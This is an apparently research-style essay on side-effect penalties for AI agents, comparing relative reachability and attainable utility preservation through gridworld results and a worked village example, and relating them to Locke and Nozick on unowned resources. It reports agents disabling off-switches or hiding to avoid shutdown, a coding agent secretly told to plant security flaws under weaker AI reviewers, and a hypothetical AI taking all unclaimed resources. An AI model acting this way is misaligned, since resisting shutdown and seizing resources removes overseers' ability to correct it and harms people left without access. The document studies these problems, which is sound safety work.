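N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y when it follows policy π, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is taken over the agent's policies. The discount γᵣ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90 and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is the probability that the agent ever gets from x to y, however many steps it takes.

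The simplest penalty based on this idea is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s back to the baseline state s′. It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare another ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at all the states in the description:

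d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

For each state x, the difference inside the brackets is how much easier x would be to reach from the baseline than from the actual state. Taking the maximum with 0 ignores states the agent has made easier to reach, so only losses count. Summing over all states and dividing by their number |S| gives the average loss.

Every state has the same weight, 1/|S|. Suppose a room has a hundred vases, each either whole or broken, nobody can mend a vase, and γᵣ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out half of all the states, so the penalty is 1/2. A second vase adds 1/4, a third adds 1/8, and the total for all hundred is just under 1. The penalty for breaking all hundred is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and an agent that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare the eleventh.

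The penalty also depends on how detailed the description is. If the description distinguishes only "vase whole" from "vase broken", the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2. If it also records which of ten shelves a whole vase is on, there are ten states with a whole vase and one with a broken vase, and the penalty is 10/11. The penalty rises because the designer described the vase in more detail, even though the vase is no more valuable. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback.

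Reachability also measures what the agent can do, since the maximum in its definition runs over the agent's own policies. If the parcel robot locks a neighbour out of the house and keeps the key, it can still bring about every state in which the door is open. Undiscounted relative reachability is then zero, even though the neighbour can't get in. The measure protects people only to the extent that their options resemble the robot's, and it also penalizes the robot for losing an ability that everyone in the village still has.

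The penalty also discounts states by how long they take to reach but ignores harm along the way, so a state one step away through a fire counts as almost fully reachable. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a toy world, so the paper proposes using a sample of representative states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then did as well as possible. Writing ∅ for the no-op, Turner and colleagues define

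Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. Dividing this sum by the agent's total prospects if it does nothing keeps the penalty from growing just because the auxiliary rewards use larger numbers. The designer can also divide by the penalty for a mild reference action.

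In most of Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run. After that, the agent can't collect anything on any auxiliary goal, so every Qᵢ drops to 0 and the penalty equals the scale. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing, and if λ is greater than 1 it never finishes.

AUP's formula compares the agent's own prospects, not states of the world, so the description people sometimes give of it, a penalty on any change to the world, is inexact. Turner has argued separately that impact is about such abilities and not about the world state. If no auxiliary goal depends on the colour of the neighbour's porch, the robot can repaint it without penalty. If the robot picks up a master key to the village, hardly anything in the village changes, but the penalty may be large because the key helps with many goals. Describing AUP as a penalty on any change fits the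 published tests better, because their auxiliary goals assigned a random reward to every state, so almost any lasting change affected some goal.

Armstrong and Levinstein had considered a similar measure as one of their alternatives. It tests whether knowing that the AI is on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set. It measures how well the world is expected to turn out according to each function, whereas AUP measures how well the agent could do if it pursued each goal itself.

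The absolute value in the AUP penalty means that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch off a factory robot. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. If it hides, it keeps its ability to pursue them. A penalty on losses alone is zero for hiding, because the robot ends up better able to pursue goals than in the baseline, where it does nothing. With the absolute value, hiding is a large change on nearly every auxiliary goal, so the penalty discourages it. But as Krakovna and colleagues noted, an agent may also avoid changes people would welcome. A robot that cleared a rockfall from the trail would be penalized for making many goals easier to pursue.

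AUP becomes nearly the same as relative reachability if the agent has one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and the penalty counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues put both into one general form, a weighted sum over sources of value. A designer could separately choose to count gains in relative reachability or leave them out of AUP.

### Choosing the weight

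The penalty's weight must be small enough for the agent to do its job but large enough to stop it from doing damage when the task reward is high. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed limiting the task reward so that no possible gain can outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. They also considered starting with a very large weight, at which the agent does nothing, and reducing it until the agent does something useful.

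They didn't trust this procedure. A designer might take a million steps through settings at which the AI does nothing, and the next step might jump over the useful settings into the dangerous ones. There might be no useful settings. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect economic policy or the development of later AI systems, in which case even the smallest action would have a large impact.

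Turner and colleagues were more optimistic. In their small worlds, a designer could apparently lower λ until the agent completed its task, with less risk of deploying an agent that was not conservative enough. They loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects the main reward is wrong. Both sides may be right about their own cases, since gridworlds leave out real-world complications such as newspapers and economic policy.

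Adjusting the penalty's weight cannot correct a measure that ignores the difference between harmless and harmful change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, chooses among several reactions, and is penalized in proportion to the mass of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a larger mass of harmless waste, such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction at any weight low enough for the plant to operate.

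### The gridworld tests

The early experiments used gridworlds, grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues combined three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines. They ran each combination 20 times, using different random numbers each time, and scaled the results so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 was the unsafe behaviour each test looked for.

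In the Sushi test, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and could get there equally fast whether or not it pushed the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left the food alone and scored 0.8. An agent penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the starting state, scored 0. The penalty counted a person eating the food as an irreversible change, so the agent took the food away from a person who was about to eat it.

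Unreachability with the same baseline didn't cause interference, but only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always 1 and gave the agent no reason to choose one action over another. All three measures came close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines.

In the test with the vase on the belt, the versions of unreachability and relative reachability that discount distance scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agent rescued the vase and then put it back. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses passed with the same baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset. With the stepwise baseline, every penalty performed well.

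The Box test used the box-pushing puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Moving the box in any direction makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability was therefore 1 for both the safe and the unsafe push, so the agent took the shorter route, which left the box in the corner. The agent scored 0 with the unreachability penalty under all three baselines, but close to 1 with relative reachability and attainable utility.

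For these scores, the experimenters tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each test and kept the one with the best average performance. Performance included whether the agent had behaved safely, which the agent couldn't observe. The results therefore show that a suitable weight existed for the successful penalties, but not that a designer who hadn't already listed the side effects could have found it.

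Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and a hidden deduction of 2 for the side effect. They averaged the performance of the basic learning version over 50 trials and used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals by default, though five were enough. They argued that if an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". But almost any goal depends on where the crate is in a world of a few squares and one crate, while a village has far more unrelated goals.

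They also removed or replaced one design choice at a time. The agents had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, complete | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
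| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The relative reachability agent here had an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The table is therefore evidence about those two choices, but little evidence about whether goals are a better basis for a penalty than states. The complete AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and the version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

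Krakovna and colleagues also ran a version of the off-switch test and got the same main result as Turner's group. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losses, but not when it was penalized for all change. With the starting-state baseline, however, Krakovna's agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, whereas Turner's disabled it unless λ was above 1.

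"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" (2020) replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete a later task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. An imaginary second agent starts the same task from the baseline state, and the bonus depends on whichever of the two takes longer, so the agent gains nothing by keeping open a possibility that would have closed anyway. In worlds without chance events, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The paper proves that in these worlds the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline.

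They also tried a neural network in place of the exact calculation. The network's agent interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. In a very small puzzle with three boxes and three coins, where the exact method ran out of memory, side effects fell from 3 stuck boxes per episode to about 1.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the shape of these penalties and changed what they measure. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapted AUP for an assistant that can't see the whole state of the world and holds a belief, a set of probabilities over possible states. In the version for a single round, the penalty is

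(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)] |

The penalty uses k auxiliary functions uᵢ, each of which rates states from 0 to 1. For each function, it compares the average rating under the assistant's current belief b with the average under the belief b′ that follows its action, then averages the differences across the functions. The penalty ranks fourth of five weighted terms, below deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task itself. Nayebi proved that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy in a one-round game waits for human approval and leaves the switch usable.

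The penalty differs from the original AUP more than its name suggests. Its functions rate states directly, so it measures ability only if the designer writes an ability into them, as Nayebi does for whether the off-switch works. It also compares the agent's action with an imaginary one that leaves the world exactly as it is. If a conveyor belt were moving the sushi, the belt would stand still in that baseline, and the agent could lose points for the belt's own movement.

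Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to choose the penalty's weight. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker AI reviewers, and penalized an action according to how far its scores departed from those of a cautious default. The weight rises after a bad outcome and falls slowly after good ones, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a target the designer sets. They tested this on 300 software repairs, with a coding agent that often had secret instructions to add a security flaw. Without the penalty, flawed code got through in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, it got through in 5.0%, though the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%. The method requires someone to determine afterwards whether each action was harmful, and Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.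 The penalty also depends on the reviewers' scores, so a change to the world that doesn't affect those scores is not penalized.

Other papers penalize harm instead of change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an action's outcome and subtracts β times the rate of harm compared with a reference action. One of its examples of harm is surgery that leaves an early-stage patient worse off than a less invasive treatment would. Both methods avoid the chemical plant's problem, but they require knowing what counts as harm.

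*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes two older measures, AUP and the future-tasks method, for protecting "the agent's own options". It proposes first limiting harm to the recipient of care, then letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes by language model agents when testing finished systems. One of its examples is ToolEmu, which replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so testers can see a risky action without real consequences.

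## The same actions scored under both rules

A village in which only four things can change is small enough to score by hand:

- the neighbour's vase, which is intact or broken;
- the wild tree, which nobody owns and which is standing or felled;
- the crystal in the sealed cave, which is whole or shattered;
- a pond that the whole village shares, which holds 0, 1, 2 or 3 fish.

At each step the parcel robot can break the vase, fell the tree, shatter the crystal, take one fish or do nothing. Nobody can mend the vase or the crystal, and the tree regrows too slowly to matter here. The pond regains one fish, up to its limit of three, in any step when nobody takes one, but it never recovers from 0. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that the villagers take no fish and leaves the robot's position out of the state description.

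That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 states. At the start everything is undamaged, the pond is full, and the robot can reach all 32 states. It reaches each one by doing the damage that state includes, then removing fish until the right number remain.

| Action | Boundary rule | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | Forbidden | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Fell the tree | Allowed | 0.50 | 0.38 |
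| Shatter the crystal | Allowed | 0.50 | 0 |
| Take one fish | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Empty the pond | Allowed | 0.75 | 0 |

The boundary rule here covers people's bodies, homes and belongings. A wider version, with a boundary around every living thing, would also forbid felling the tree. The other two columns show penalties before the designer multiplies them by a weight. They are in different units, so the vase's 0.34 under AUP can't be compared directly with its 0.50 under relative reachability.

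### Counting the states the robot loses

The relative reachability column is undiscounted and counts only losses. Each action's penalty is the share of the 32 states that the robot could still reach after doing nothing for that step but can't reach after the action.

Half of the 32 states have an intact vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can't reach any of those 16, so the penalty is 16/32 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for both the tree and the crystal. Krakovna and colleagues work through a smaller case in an appendix, with two vases and four states, where the penalty for breaking one vase is also 1/2.

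Taking one fish leaves two, and the pond refills if the robot waits, so all 32 states are still reachable and the penalty is 0. The penalty for taking a second fish is also 0, for the same reason. Taking the third fish empties the pond, which then stays empty. The robot can no longer reach any state with one, two or three fish, which is 24 of the 32, so the penalty is 0.75.

With a discount of 0.99 per step, even the first fish brings a penalty of 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. The full, undamaged village is now one step away instead of zero, and no other state is further away than before.

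As in the room with a hundred vases, the penalty for each act is smaller the more the robot has already destroyed. After it breaks the vase, it has 16 reachable states left, and felling the tree removes 8 of them, for a penalty of 0.25. Shattering the crystal then adds 0.125, and emptying the pond about 0.09. If the robot empties the pond first, the penalty for the vase is 0.125, and the penalty for the crystal, if it comes last, is 0.03. The penalties total 31/32 in any order, since the robot always ends up with one state out of 32. The boundary rule protects the vase equally whatever the robot has done before.

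### Comparing prospects on three goals

For AUP, the designer picks three auxiliary goals, each of which gives 1 point for every step on which its condition holds. The conditions are that the vase is intact, that the tree is standing, and that the robot holds timber, which it gets by felling the tree. Each step of delay multiplies a point's value by 0.9, so a goal that the robot satisfies from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that it can satisfy only from the next step on is worth 9.

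| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Break the vase | Fell the tree | Shatter the crystal or take a fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tree standing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Robot holds timber | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Total change from doing nothing | | 10 | 11 | 0 |

If the robot does nothing this step, it can still fell the tree on the next one, so its timber prospects are 9. Felling the tree now raises them to 10 and drops the tree goal from 10 to 0. AUP counts both the gain of 1 and the loss of 10, for a total of 11. It then divides by the total for doing nothing, 10 + 10 + 9 = 29, so the penalties are 10/29 = 0.34 for the vase and 11/29 = 0.38 for the tree. If only losses counted, both penalties would be 0.34.

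The crystal and the pond carry no penalty because none of the goals depends on them. Adding a fourth goal, worth 1 point for every step on which the crystal is whole, would raise the scale to 39 and the crystal's penalty to 10/39 = 0.26. It would also lower the vase's penalty from 0.34 to 0.26. Each added goal protects one more thing but weakens the protection of everything else unless the designer raises λ.

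The order of the damage matters here too, but in the opposite direction. Once the robot has felled the tree and holds the timber, its prospects from doing nothing are 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 10/20 = 0.5, up from 0.34.

Random goals like those Turner and colleagues used in their tests would produce some penalty for the crystal. For larger settings, they speculated that a few goals related to the task would be enough. Their example is an agent trained to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and later given a more ambitious job with a penalty based on what it learned from those three tasks. That agent would be careful with vases and widget machinery but would have no reason to be careful in a cave.

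### What the robot does with these scores

Each of the robot's three shortcuts saves it a minute, which is worth 1 point. We assume that the run continues after the delivery and that the robot adds up its points and penalties.

Under relative reachability, the robot leaves everything alone only when the weight β is above about 3.4, and below that it breaks everything. Each shortcut earns 1 point, but the penalty is 0.5β for the first, 0.25β for the second and 0.125β for the third. All three together earn 3 points and incur a penalty of 0.875β. At β = 2 the robot gains nothing from a single shortcut, but even at β = 3 it comes out about 0.4 points ahead by taking all three. No value of β makes it spare the vase and take the other two shortcuts, as the boundary rule requires.

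Under AUP the robot always shatters the crystal, because doing so carries no penalty. What happens to the vase and the tree depends on λ. Below about 1.9 the robot destroys both, and above 2.9 it spares both. In between, it breaks the vase and spares the tree, because breaking the vase carries a slightly smaller penalty and, once the vase is broken, felling the tree would carry a penalty of 11/19 = 0.58. This is the opposite of the boundary rule's result for those two objects, and it comes entirely from a timber goal that the designer may have added without considering the tree.

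### Changing the list of states

If the designer leaves the crystal out of the state description, 16 states remain. Shattering the crystal then doesn't change the state, so the penalty is 0. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 8/16 = 0.5, and no one could tell from the other scores that anything is missing.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) treats omissions like this as inevitable, since no model of an open environment is complete. In one of its examples, a self-driving car has been carefully tested for following traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians, but it drives fast through puddles and soaks people on the pavement. The paper also distinguishes observing an effect from recognizing that it is bad. A robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Relative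 reachability only requires observing the effect, because it penalizes any lost state. This is its main advantage over a list of forbidden acts, and it is why the crystal in the village gets any protection.

As with the vase on ten shelves, the penalty also depends on how finely the designer divides the states. Emptying the pond gets a penalty of 0.75, more than breaking the vase, only because the designer counts the fish up to three. Recording just "some fish" or "no fish" would make the penalty 0.5, and counting up to nine would make it 0.9. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer may not control this choice in an advanced system, which might predict its own effects better if it changed its own features. The penalty for emptying the pond could then change without anyone deciding to change it.

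Adding a villager, who is alive or dead, brings the number of states to 64. The villager is alive in 32 of them, so the penalty for killing the villager is 32/64 = 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. If the robot has already destroyed the vase, the tree and the crystal, the penalty for killing the villager is 0.06.

AUP does no better with these goals. With the original three, the penalty for killing the villager is 0. If the designer adds a goal worth 1 point for every step on which the villager is alive, the penalty is 10/39 = 0.26 for killing the villager and 11/39 = 0.28 for felling the tree. The boundary rule correctly forbids both killing the villager and breaking the vase, but it doesn't rank them either. If the robot's brakes fail on a slope and it must hit one of them, a rule that only forbids crossing boundaries gives it no reason to hit the vase instead of the villager.

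### Putting weights on the states

With the learned weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggested, the penalty becomes the share of the total weight on states the robot can no longer reach.

Suppose the designer puts 99% of the weight on states in which the villager is alive and otherwise spreads it evenly. The penalty for killing the villager is then 0.99, but the penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5, so killing is penalized only about twice as much. To make the penalty for killing a hundred times as large, the designer has to lower the vase's penalty to 0.01 or less, which means putting at least 99% of the weight on states in which the vase is already broken. The weights measure how much it matters that the robot could still reach a state, not how good the state is, and the robot can reach a state with a broken vase from anywhere.

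A simpler method, which Krakovna mentioned on AXRP, is to weight sets of states. Suppose one set contains every state in which the villager is alive and has a weight of 100, and another contains every state in which the vase is intact and has a weight of 1. Killing the villager then adds a penalty of 100, and breaking the vase adds 1. The order of the damage no longer matters, because felling the tree doesn't affect whether the robot can reach some state with an intact vase. But the designer now has to list the things that matter and weight each one, and an impact penalty was attractive because it seemed to make such a list unnecessary.

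Researchers disagree about how much of the original ambition this gives up. Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) argues that some knowledge of human preferences is unavoidable. In its example, a robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick in a bucket whose water has a slightly different balance of salts. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing it is hard. If the bucket holds the water from a dead husband's last bath, nothing can undo it. The physical event is the same in all three cases, so whether it can be undone depends on what people care about. Armstrong added that always avoiding the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because almost every action does irreparable harm by the standards of some possible goal, and a robot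 that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

An appendix by Krakovna and colleagues contains a version of reachability that could use this knowledge. It gives partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a similar state at distance δ from the target. If the designer sets the distance between the original bucket and the refilled one at 0, the original counts as fully reachable after the kick. At a distance of 1 it counts as 0.37 reachable, and at an infinite distance as unreachable. The formula works with any of these distances, but the designer has to choose one, and Armstrong's three cases require three different choices.

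Turner replied that AUP isn't meant to measure how much people are affected. Kicking the bucket would change the robot's prospects on most goals, so the robot would walk around it. Another commenter thought AUP might even penalize the kick by the right amount, since the robot's prospects on a goal that needs the water would fall by roughly the effort of mixing a replacement. That would work for the industrial bucket but not for the bath water, which can't be replaced. Krakovna agreed with Armstrong on the main point, that a measure with no information about preferences can't distinguish valuable water from worthless water.

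Krakovna does not think this defeats impact penalties. In the same discussion, Krakovna argued that they only have to require less information about preferences than learning human values in general does, and that a designer could infer some of it from the starting state, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. Armstrong agreed that a partial account might be enough, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. On AXRP, Krakovna was less sure that learning the weights would be easier than learning values outright, but added that people can inspect a separate low-impact term in the reward by itself.

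Designers want an impact penalty partly to limit the damage if they have given the agent the wrong values. If they learn the penalty's weights from the same people and by the same methods as the rest of the reward, the same mistake can make both wrong.

Some later methods assume that the agent will learn what to avoid. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, learns a penalty function for side effects from human feedback. Asking people about 32 states would be easy, but each new object with two conditions doubles the number of states, and twenty such objects make more than a million. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that feedback is expensive, that it may be biased or late, and that the agent's description of the world may not match people's own. For example, villagers who have never heard of the cave will not mention the crystal.

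Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a way to use a learned penalty without a weight like β. The designer sets the slack, which is the most task reward the agent may give up, and the agent reduces side effects as far as it can within that limit. With a slack of 1 point, the parcel robot takes one detour to avoid whatever people rated as worst. With a slack of 0, it takes no detours, even if the shortcut runs over the villager. They warn that the method is unsuitable where safety is critical, because it puts the task first. A robot that puts the task second, as in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, goes around the villager however long it takes.

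## Testing both rules on unowned resources

The plain boundary rule would let the parcel robot fell every wild tree on the hill, because felling the last one crosses no more boundaries than felling the first.

An unowned resource is something that lies inside no agent's boundary and that anyone could take, such as wild timber, a spring in an empty desert or ore on an asteroid. A pond that a village already fishes together does not count, because each villager has a stake in it.

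Taking an unowned thing can also create a new boundary. Once the robot has stacked the logs in its owner's yard, they belong to the owner, and every other robot that follows the rule must leave them alone. If the rule counts AI systems as agents, a robot could own what it takes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI rights for human safety*, argue that the law should let AI systems hold property, make contracts and bring claims for damages. They argue that humans and AIs by default each do best by disabling the other, and that trade would give both sides something to lose by fighting. Under such a law, an AI that reached a spring first might own it, and the boundary rule would then protect the spring from people.

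### Locke's conditions

The philosopher John Locke set limits on this kind of taking in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He starts from the claim that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers acorns under a wild oak has mixed labour with them, which makes the acorns theirs without anyone else's consent. Locke argues that if gathering food required the consent of all mankind, people would have starved despite the plenty around them.

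Locke sets two conditions on taking unowned resources. The taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and may take only as much as they can use before it spoils. Someone who drinks from a river harms nobody, because a whole river of the same water remains. Someone who kills a deer and lets the meat rot has taken from a neighbour's share.

The boundary rule doesn't require an agent to leave enough and as good for others or to avoid spoilage. If the parcel robot fells one tree in a forest of a thousand to clear the trail, it leaves enough and as good. Leaving the trunk to rot would violate the spoilage condition, while using it for a bridge would satisfy it. The boundary rule permits the felling in both cases, and relative reachability penalizes both equally because the standing tree can't be restored.

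Locke's examples also show how easily a rule-writer can misjudge what is unowned. He considers uncultivated land waste and treats much of America as land that anyone may enclose. He writes of its "vacant places" while also describing the nations that live there and a king who rules a large and fertile territory. A boundary rule that recognized only fences and title deeds would make the same mistake about land used by herders, or by anyone else who doesn't enclose it.

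### Nozick's version and the sole waterhole

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), accepted that property can begin with taking but doubted that mixing labour explains it. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him its owner or just lose him his juice. It is also unclear how much a person acquires by labour. An astronaut who clears a place on Mars might own that plot or the whole planet, and someone who fences a field might own only the fence and the ground under it. A designer who lets taking create new boundaries has to settle how much each act acquires, since an AI that owned whatever it fenced could acquire a continent by building a fence around it.

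Nozick judges a taking by whether it makes others worse off. He first shows that a strict reading of Locke's condition, that a taker must leave enough and as good for others, would forbid all taking. Suppose people take plots of land one after another until somebody finds none left. Whoever took the last plot failed to leave enough and as good, so that taking was not allowed. But then whoever took the second-last plot left the next person with nothing they could legitimately take, so that wasn't allowed either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier taking, including the first. A robot bound by the strict condition could never fell a tree in a finite forest.

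Nozick avoids this result by distinguishing between late arrivals losing the chance to take something for themselves and losing the use of something they were free to use before. His condition counts only the loss of use. Late arrivals have no complaint if there is still land they can use freely, even though they can't own any. A taking that does deprive others of use is still allowed if the taker fully compensates them.

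His main example of a violation is taking the only waterhole in a desert and charging whatever one likes for the water. He cites an older version by the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, in which someone reaches the only water a few miles ahead of other travellers and takes it all. The limit also applies to an owner whose waterhole becomes the only one because all the others dry up, even though the owner did not cause this. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

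A plain boundary rule gives the wrong answer about the sailor, because the sailor is inside the owner's region without permission. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline gives the wrong answer about the wells that dry up. They would have dried up anyway, so a robot that keeps its own well locked has changed nothing and incurs no penalty.

Nozick's condition that people be no worse off than they would otherwise be also needs a baseline, and he admits that he has not worked out which one. He does think the baseline is low. Societies with private property are so much more productive than life without it that he expects hardly anyone to fall below it, outside catastrophes and desert islands. By that standard, an AI could take every unclaimed mineral deposit on Earth if its products left people richer than they would have been in a world where nobody could own land. A designer who wants a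 tighter limit needs a higher baseline, such as how people would have fared if nobody had switched the AI on.

Some libertarians reject any such condition. Michael Makovi argued in 2015 that it defeats its own purpose, and Stephan Kinsella includes the argument in *Down With the Lockean Proviso*. On this view, people establish property when things become scarce, to reduce conflict over them. A condition that withdraws property rights once there is not enough left for everyone would therefore withdraw them just when people need them. This worry is reasonable when there are many claimants of similar strength, but it has less force if one AI takes everything, because the property right then protects the AI from the people it has left with nothing.

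### Felling ten wild trees

Suppose the hill has ten wild trees that don't regrow, and the robot fells them one at a time. If the state description records each tree separately, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for the k-th tree is 2⁻ᵏ, as with the hundred vases. If the description records only how many trees are standing, there are 11 states and each felling makes one more of them unreachable, so the penalty is 1/11 for every tree.

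To test AUP, we give the robot one auxiliary goal per tree, worth 10 for as long as that tree stands. If m trees are standing and the robot does nothing, the goals have a total value of 10m. Felling one tree lowers that total by 10, so the penalty is 10/(10m), or 1/m.

| Felling | Relative reachability, each tree recorded | Relative reachability, trees only counted | AUP, one goal per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
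| 1st | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.11 |
| 5th | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.17 |
| 9th | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 10th | 0.001 | 0.091 | 1.00 |

Locke's condition is easy to meet while many trees remain and gets harder as they run out. But relative reachability gives the smallest penalty for taking the last tree if it treats each tree as distinct. If it only counts the trees, the penalty is the same for each one.

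AUP's penalty rises as Locke would want, but only because the formula divides by the total value the robot can still get from its goals. If the designer adds ninety goals unrelated to trees, also worth 10 each, the penalty rises from just 0.010 for the first tree to 0.011 for the last.

Now suppose the timber from each tree is worth 1 point. With separate trees, the robot fells all ten if β is below about 10 and none if β is higher. With counted trees, the threshold is 11. No value of β makes the robot fell only some of the trees. Under AUP with the ten tree goals and λ = 3.5, the robot fells seven and stops. The penalty for the seventh is 3.5/4 = 0.88 points, less than its timber is worth, and the penalty for the eighth would be 3.5/3 = 1.17.

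The designer can get a similar result from relative reachability by putting weight on a set of states, as with the villager and the vase. Suppose the set contains every state with at least three trees standing, and the penalty depends only on whether the robot can still reach that set. The robot then receives no penalty for the first seven fellings and the full penalty for the eighth. This is close to a version of "enough, and as good" that a program can check. But the designer has to decide that three trees are enough, which depends on how many people need timber, and the state description doesn't include that information.

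### Fencing the waterhole

An agent can take control of a resource without consuming any of it. Suppose the robot fences the only waterhole in a desert, locks the gate and keeps the key. The water is still there and the robot has touched nobody, so the boundary rule permits the fence. If the fence creates a new protected region, the rule also forbids a thirsty traveller's robot from cutting the lock.

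Undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize the fence itself, as with the neighbour's locked house, but it can penalize a death that follows. Suppose a traveller who will die without water is on the way, and the state description records whether the gate is open and whether the traveller is alive, giving four possible states.

With the inaction rollouts that Krakovna and colleagues use, the robot would be penalized for the death. In the rollout with the fence, the traveller dies after n steps, and from then on the robot can't reach the two states in which the traveller is alive. Their formula multiplies the weight of each later step by a factor γ, so the penalty is 0.5 × γⁿ. If γ is 0.99, the penalty is 0.45 for a death ten steps after the robot locks the gate, 0.18 after a hundred steps, and about 0.00002 after a thousand. If the robot acts once a second and the traveller takes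 a day to die of thirst, the death adds practically nothing to the penalty, so the designer would have to set γ much closer to 1.

The simulation also leaves out what the robot will do with the key. The robot might let travellers die, sell them water for everything they own, or open the gate to all who ask. The robot does nothing in the simulated future, so the penalty for building the fence is the same in all three cases. For Nozick, what the robot does with the key matters most. Charging travellers everything they own would violate his condition, but giving water to everyone who used to drink there would not.

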